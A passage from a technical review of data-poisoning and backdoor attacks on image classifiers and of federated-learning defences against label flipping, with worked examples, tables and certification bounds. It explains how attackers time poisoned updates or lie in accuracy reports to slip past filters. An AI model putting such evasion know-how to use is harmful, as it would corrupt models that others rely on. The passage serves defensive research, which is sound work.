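With *V* equally common victim classes, the attacking label has the highest score by a margin of 1/*V*. The same rule therefore works for every victim class, but the margin shrinks as the attacker adds classes. Real linear models often score the true digit well below 1, so the attacking label needs a lower score to beat it.

An ordinary digit is normally blank where the patch would go, so the patch's weight adds nothing to its scores, and held-out images without the patch can show almost no bias toward the attacking label. In Granziol and Flynn's linear-regression experiment, 98.35% of digits were classified as 0 with the full four-pixel patch, compared with 1.43% without it. The share was about 13% with one pixel, 48% with two and 88% with three, which fits a model in which each pixel adds a similar amount to the score for 0.

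Granziol and Flynn also derive how the effect depends on the number of poisons, though only for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and inputs that are random noise. If a share θ of the data carries a trigger of strength α and the label +1, the average output on new triggered inputs, without regularisation, should be

$$\frac{\alpha^2\theta}{1 + \alpha^2\theta}$$

At first the effect grows in proportion to the number of poisons, and then it levels off. A trigger twice as strong does as much as four times as many poisons. (The published formula is twice as large. That appears to be a slip, because the output would then approach 2 although every triggered training example has the label +1.)

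For neural networks, the training procedure also affects how often the trigger works. When the same researchers poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 77.2% of the time with one step size but only 2.4% of the time with a step size a third as large. When they poisoned 1%, it succeeded more than 90% of the time with either step size.

Deep networks also seem to learn a rule shared across the victim classes. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and examined the features that a network passes to its last layer. Without the trigger, the averages of the nine victim classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the attacking label's class, so the network still kept ordinary images of those classes well apart from the attacking label. The trigger reduced these distances to 1.1 to 1.8 units, or 0.2 to 0.3 of their original values. This fits Jha and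 colleagues' finding that attacking nine classes with a trigger takes far fewer than nine times as many changed labels as attacking one.

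## Detecting the push and proving limits on it

A search for wrong labels misses clean-label poisons, but in federated learning the developer cannot search the data at all, because it stays with the participants, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some participants, each trains it on its own data, and the server averages the parameters they return. A dishonest participant can relabel all its stop-sign images as speed limits, and the server will receive only the trained parameters, which differ slightly from those that correct labels would have produced.

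### Participants who relabel a whole class

Tolpegin and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images evenly among 50 participants and ran 200 rounds of training, with five participants in each round. The malicious participants relabelled all their dog images as cats. Without poisoning, the model recognised 69.2% of held-out dog images. The table gives the average drop in recall over ten runs, next to the drop expected if the model reproduced the proportions of labels in its training data, as networks that memorise tend to do.

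| Malicious participants | Dog recall lost (points) | Loss expected from label proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 20.8 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 27.7 |

Every participant held about the same number of dogs, so when 10% of participants were malicious, about 10% of dogs carried the label "cat". The two columns roughly agree up to 10%. Above that, the damage is about twice what we would expect from the labels, and Tolpegin and colleagues don't explain why.

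The attack's effect depends heavily on when malicious participants take part. When they took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up about as good as a clean one. If the last round included at least one malicious participant, the final model recognised 57.5% of dogs, compared with 73.1% if all five participants were honest. With 10% malicious participants, about 42% of rounds include at least one, so the outcome depends partly on luck. An attacker can improve the odds by keeping its devices plugged in and online when honest users' devices are not.

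Relabelling airplanes as birds often reduced the victim class's recall more than relabelling dogs as cats did, even though the clean model confused dogs and cats more than any other pair and rarely mistook an airplane for a bird.

### The trace in the output weights

Each of a network's outputs has its own list of weights, which multiply the features *φ* from the layer before. One training example *x* changes the weights of output *k* by

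$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,\phi(x)$$

where *η* is the step size, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability the model gives to class *k*, and *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. For the stop sign in the earlier softmax example, to which the half-trained model gave a probability of 0.53 for the correct label, the factor in brackets is:

| Output | Honest participant, label A | Malicious participant, label T |
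|---|---|---|
| A (stop) | +0.47 | −0.53 |
| B (yield) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| C (no parking) | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| T (speed limit) | −0.20 | +0.80 |

The two participants push the weights for A and T in opposite directions and update those for B and C identically. For this photograph, the angle between their updates is 147 degrees on the A and T weights and zero on the rest. As the model learns the bystander classes, everyone's updates to those outputs shrink, but the updates from honest and malicious participants still conflict on stop signs.

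Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, measured the trace on a network with 11 million parameters. One participant trained it on CIFAR-10 images twice, first honestly and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. They compared the two updates:

| Part of the update | Angle between honest and malicious versions |
|---|---|
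| All parameters | 0.4° |
| All ten outputs | 69° |
| The cat and dog outputs | 115° |
| The other eight outputs | 18° |

A server that compared complete updates would find almost no difference between malicious and honest ones, because only a few thousand of the millions of weights reveal the attack. *FL-Defender* (2022) similarly argues that even within the last layer, many values unrelated to the attack can make it hard to detect.

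### From a visible pattern to a filter

Tolpegin and colleagues had already used part of this trace. For a class that might be under attack, they took the weights for that class's output from every update, compressed them to two numbers with principal component analysis, and plotted the results. Malicious and honest participants formed separate groups, even when only 2% were malicious. If the victim class is unknown, the server has to repeat this for every class. They reported only plots, without detection or false-alarm rates, and tested only on evenly divided data.

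Jebreel and colleagues turned the pattern into an automatic filter, which later papers call LFighter. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Add up the size of all participants' updates for each output, and pick the two outputs with the largest totals.
2. Keep only the weights of those two outputs and sort the participants into two groups by similarity.
3. For each participant, find the largest angle between its update and any other in its group, then average these angles over the group.
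4. Multiply each group's average angle by its share of the participants.
5. Discard the group with the lower score and average the updates of the other.

Suppose one group has 14 participants and an average angle of 80 degrees, and the other has 6 and an average of 40. The scores are 56 and 12, so the server discards the smaller group. If both groups had ten participants, the scores would be 40 and 20, and the server would still discard the more uniform group. The rule relies on attackers resembling one another more than honest participants do, and it always discards somebody, even when nobody is malicious.

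The filter worked on digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews with up to half the participants malicious. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data and 40% attackers, accuracy on the victim class varied from round to round under plain averaging, with a standard deviation of 28% of its mean. The filter reduced this to 15%, close to the 14% without any attack.

### When several victims share one label

Jebreel and colleagues tested one victim class at a time. If malicious participants relabelled both stop signs and yield signs as speed limits, the conflict would appear in the outputs for stop signs (A), yield signs (B) and speed limits (T). A and B would each show the usual disagreement over their own signs, while both sets of relabelled signs would push T. The T weights should therefore stand out more as the attacker adds victim classes. A filter limited to two outputs would probably choose T and one of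 the victims, which should be enough to catch participants who relabel both.

An attacker with many participants could instead have half of them relabel stop signs and the other half relabel yield signs. If the filter chose A and T, the second half would look honest on A, and their updates on T would point toward the features of yield signs rather than stop signs. The server would have to sort three kinds of participant into two groups, and the attackers would no longer be especially alike. Tolpegin and colleagues' class-by-class plots might work better, since anyone relabelling yield signs should stand out in the plot for B.

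The nearest experimental evidence comes from *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), in which attackers swapped the labels of all ten CIFAR-10 classes in pairs, such as airplanes with automobiles. Every class was a victim, but each had its own attacking label. With evenly divided data, LFighter found all eight attackers among 20 participants and excluded nobody else, although the conflict involved ten outputs and the filter used only two. However, all eight attackers made the same swaps, so the experiment doesn't test attackers who divide the victims among themselves.

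### When honest participants hold few classes

On moderately uneven data, LFighter detected only 46% of Rahman and colleagues' attackers. On strongly uneven data, it detected 21% and wrongly excluded 28% of the honest participants. A participant with no stop signs only ever pushes the output for "stop" down, as an attacker does. In the extreme case, an honest participant with only speed limits and a malicious one with only relabelled stop signs both train on a single label, T, and their updates differ only in the features attached to that label.

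Jebreel and colleagues tried this extreme case with 100 participants who each held examples of only one digit. Four of the ten participants with 7s relabelled them as 1s, and their updates were close to those of the ten honest participants with 1s. For such data, the server therefore forms as many groups as it needs, looks for two groups that push the same output hardest, and discards the smaller. This worked in their tests, but the method needs fewer attackers than honest participants with the attacking label. With three victim classes and four attackers in each, twelve attackers would push toward "1". If the server put all twelve in one group, it would discard the ten honest participants with 1s instead.

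Older defences do badly here for a different reason. One takes the median of all updates for each parameter, so a few extreme values have no influence. If only ten participants in 100 have any 7s, the median participant has none, and the model hardly learns to recognise 7s. In most of these tests the median brought the attack success rate down to 0%, but overall accuracy or accuracy on 7s was poor, so the attack success rate alone is not enough to judge the defence.

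A server with some clean data can check each class directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, found that existing robust averaging methods coped with label flipping when digit images were divided evenly among participants, but not when they were divided unevenly. In their scheme, the server tests the shared model on clean examples and gives each class a risk value, which is high if accuracy on that class is low. It then tests each participant's model, multiplies its accuracy on each class by that class's risk, and adds up the results. The server averages only the models with the highest totals.

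The sum covers several victim classes without change, since each gets a high risk value. But a class can also have low accuracy without an attack. In Li and colleagues' uneven data, the unattacked model recognised only about 60% of 5s and often mistook 5s for 8s. An honest participant who holds no 5s may also score badly on them. The server also needs correctly labelled examples of every class, which it may not have if the data are private.

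Rahman and colleagues avoid the need for clean data by asking participants how well the shared model predicts their labels. An attacker's relabelled stop signs count as errors as long as the model still recognises them, so its accuracy looks low. Honest participants with difficult classes would also report low accuracy, so the server first calculates what each participant should report:

$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k \pi_{jk}\,\hat{A}_k$$

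Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the accuracy that participant *j* reports, *π<sub>jk</sub>* is the share of its examples with label *k*, and *Â<sub>k</sub>* is the model's accuracy on label *k*, pooled over all participants' reports. A negative *r<sub>j</sub>* is suspicious. The server also checks whether a participant's last-layer update points in an unusual direction.

The pooling creates a problem when several victim classes share one label, because all the relabelled examples count toward the accuracy on T. Suppose ten equal classes are spread evenly across participants, 40% of whom are malicious, and the model recognises 95% of genuine speed limits but misclassifies 4% of victim examples as speed limits. With one victim class, 29% of the examples labelled T are false, and the gap in *r* between honest and malicious participants is 6.5 percentage points. With three, 55% are false and the gap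 is 12.4 points. The attackers have relabelled three times as many examples, but the gap has less than doubled because their own reports have lowered the accuracy on T that the server compares them against.

On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, the method found every attacker, excluded no honest participant, and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. On strongly uneven data, it found 23 of 24 attackers over three runs, but only one of the 24 when they lied by reporting the model's accuracy on their original, correct labels. Some classes belonged mostly to attackers, so their reports made up most of the pooled accuracy for those classes. The direction check did not help because honest updates already varied too much. However, without the correction, the server excluded an average of 18 of 20 participants when all of them were honest.

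Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, take a different approach and learn what honest last-layer updates look like during 5 to 15 opening rounds. After that, the server rejects updates that are too unlike the early ones. The data were uneven, and 5% to 25% of the 50 participants were malicious. With 25% malicious and five opening rounds, recall on the victim class was:

| Data | GShield | Four other defences |
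|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 76.8% | under 1% |
| Network intrusions | 83.7% | 53–60% |
| Clothing images | 92.3% | 81–89% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 85–87% |

The gains are large on network traffic and more modest on images. They depend on nobody attacking during the opening rounds, which the experiments guaranteed by adding the attackers afterwards. Tolpegin and colleagues found that early poisoning wears off, but it could still help an attacker against this defence, because the server could learn from it to treat malicious updates as normal.

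### Training against simulated label flips

A developer who holds all the data can prepare for wrong labels by deliberately training on them. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes such a method, FLORAL, which builds on support vector machines. As in the 2012 attack, each training example has a number α that measures its influence on the boundary. FLORAL ranks the examples by α, flips the labels of a random half of the most influential ones, takes one training step on the altered data, and repeats. This should make the final boundary depend less on any small set of labels.

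The main tests had two classes. On 2,000 points in a plane, with a quarter of the labels wrong, FLORAL ended with 76.8% accuracy and an ordinary SVM with 71.7%. On film reviews with 40% wrong labels, the language model RoBERTa reached 77.2%, an ordinary SVM using features taken from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, and FLORAL, which also used RoBERTa features, reached 86.4%. Nearly all of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM, and FLORAL's simulated flips added about half a point.

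For more than two classes, Bal and colleagues train one "this class or not" classifier per class, each with its own simulated attacker. Changing a label from "stop" to "speed limit" takes a correct example from the stop-sign classifier and gives a false one to the speed-limit classifier. If a real attacker relabels 100 examples from each of three victim classes as the attacking label T, each victim's classifier has 100 wrong labels but the classifier for T has 300. Simulated attackers with equal budgets would therefore prepare the classifier for T too weakly, or the others more than necessary. A developer who suspected a particular attacking label could give its simulated attacker a larger budget, although the two-class results don't show how well that would work.

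FLORAL also assumes that the attacker picks influential examples roughly as the simulation does. Bal and colleagues tested it against three other published attacks with good results, but they acknowledge that it may work less well against other kinds of attack.

SecureLearn, another defence for data held in one place, was designed for multi-class models and is meant to work without knowledge of the attack. Paracha (2026) presents it in a doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*. Neural networks trained with it kept at least 97% recall against every attack tested. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, kept at least 84% recall when an attack that disturbs outliers had poisoned 20% of the data. The defence did poorly with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, whose recall on MNIST digits fell as low as 57%.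 It lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. These figures all measure recall or accuracy, so they give little evidence of how well the defence resists a directed attack.

### Counting votes for each label

Experiments can only show that a defence withstands the attacks someone has tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. One way to get a certificate is to split the training data into 100 separate parts, without using the labels, and train a model on each. The 100 models vote on every new photograph. Each training label belongs to only one part, so changing it can change at most one vote per photograph.

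Suppose that for a photograph of a stop sign, 60 models vote for A, 25 for T and 15 for C. An attacker who wants T does best to switch models from A to T, because each switch narrows the gap by two. After 17 switches, A still leads by 43 to 42. After 18, T leads by 43 to 42. Moving the prediction to C takes 23 switches, which leaves C ahead of A by 38 to 37. If ties go to A, the number of corrupted models needed to put label *c* ahead of A is

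$$k_c = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_c}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the votes and the half brackets mean rounding down. For yield (B), which has no votes, it is 31.

Certificates usually give only the weakest of these guarantees, which here is that changing any 17 labels will not alter the prediction. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label may need to change many more.

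The formula compares only A and the attacker's label, T, but a third label can have more votes than both. Suppose the votes are 50 for A, 40 for C and 10 for T. After 21 switches from A to T, T leads A by 31 to 29, but C wins with 40. To make T win, the attacker needs 24 switches, 17 from A and 7 from C. Changing the prediction to C takes only 6 switches from A. The certificate for "the prediction stays A" is therefore 5, while the certificate for "the prediction does not become T" is 23.

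### The exact certificate of 2026

The vote count assumes that a single changed training label gives the attacker complete control of a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. For each model and each wrong class, they calculate the fewest training labels an attacker must change to make the model vote for that class.

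Suppose that in the first example, every model that votes for A needs five changed labels to switch to T but only three to switch to C, and that the other models need at least as many. Moving the final prediction to T takes 18 × 5 = 90 changed labels, and moving it to C takes 23 × 3 = 69. C is now the easier target, although it has fewer votes. The certificate rises from 17 changed labels to 68.

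To find the cost for a single model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a known result about extremely wide neural networks, which behave like simpler methods that compare a new input with every training example. If the developer also limits how strongly training can fit individual examples, all of them count equally in the SVM version. The score for label *c* is then just the total similarity between the new input *x* and the training examples with that label:

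$$s_c = \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} Q(x, x_i)$$

Suppose a photograph has a total similarity of 12 to examples labelled "stop", 6 to those labelled "speed limit" and 4 to those labelled "no parking". Relabelling a stop sign as T moves its similarity from the "stop" total to T's total. The attacker starts with the most similar stop signs, whose similarities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If T is "speed limit", four changes leave "stop" ahead by 9.2 to 8.8, and a fifth puts "speed limit" ahead by 9.3 to 8.7. If T is "no parking", overtaking "stop" takes all seven changes.

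With more than two classes, the exact amount of poisoning needed to reach a particular label is hard to compute in general, because the attacker may also have to keep other labels from winning. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore calculate lower and upper bounds for each label. The minimum over all wrong labels is easier to compute. If another label overtakes T while the attacker is pushing T past A, reaching that label took no more poisoning than reaching T, so the server can ignore third labels when looking for the minimum. The result is exact for a single model, and for a vote the lower and upper bounds nearly coincide in the paper's plots.

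They tested the method on two sets of images in ten classes. Half of the correctly classified test images could withstand at least this many changed labels:

| Training data | Separate models | Changed labels withstood |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 |

Earlier work favoured very large numbers of models because each added a vote the attacker had to win. These results suggest that a few models, each trained on more data, can be harder to poison. A single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, while the older vote-counting method had none beyond 500.

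The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks it is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the width grows. The limit on fitting individual examples can reduce accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST models use features that another network learned from all the training images without labels. The proof for these models therefore covers wrong labels but not altered or added images, so it does not cover clean-label attacks.

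Even 219 changed labels is far fewer than the roughly 2,500 that the majority rule requires to move a whole CIFAR-10 class. The certificate, however, concerns the fewest label changes that could switch one image's prediction to any other class, so the two figures measure different things.

### Several victims, one set of corrupted models

An attacker with several victim classes can sometimes use the same corrupted models against more than one of them. Suppose the 100 models vote 60 for A, 25 for T and 15 for C on a stop sign, and 55 for B, 30 for T and 15 for C on a yield sign. Changing the stop sign's result to T takes 18 corrupted models, and changing the yield sign's takes 13. The attacker can do both with 18 models instead of 31. At least 15 models must have voted correctly on both signs, because 60 and 55 add up to 115, which is 15 more than the number of models. The attacker can corrupt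 13 of those and 5 others that voted for A.

That calculation assumes that a corrupted model gives whatever answers the attacker wants. When the attacker has to change labels one by one, the changes needed for each photograph may add up. If a model takes five relabelled stop signs to move the first photograph and four relabelled yield signs to move the second, and neither set of changes helps with the other photograph, the attacker needs nine changes in that model. If the two kinds of sign look alike, some of the changes may help move both photographs. The total lies between the larger of the two separate numbers and their sum.

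Per-label costs can still limit an attack on whole classes. Let *S* be a set of held-out signs from all the victim classes, and let *m<sub>T</sub>(x)* be a proven lower bound on the number of changed labels needed to move sign *x* to T, with zero for signs that the clean model already labels T. With *r* changed labels, the attack success rate satisfies

$$\text{ASR}(r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|S|}\,\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[m_T(x) \le r\big]$$

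The right-hand side is the share of signs that the attacker could move if each sign were targeted separately. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' main results give only the minimum over all wrong labels, which can also serve as *m<sub>T</sub>* but makes the limit looser. Suppose the developer tests 100 stop signs and 100 yield signs, and finds that 30 stop signs and 10 yield signs could each be moved to T by changing 20 labels or fewer. Then no choice of 20 labels can move more than 40 of the 200 signs. The real maximum may be well below 40, because the 20 labels that move one stop sign may not move another.
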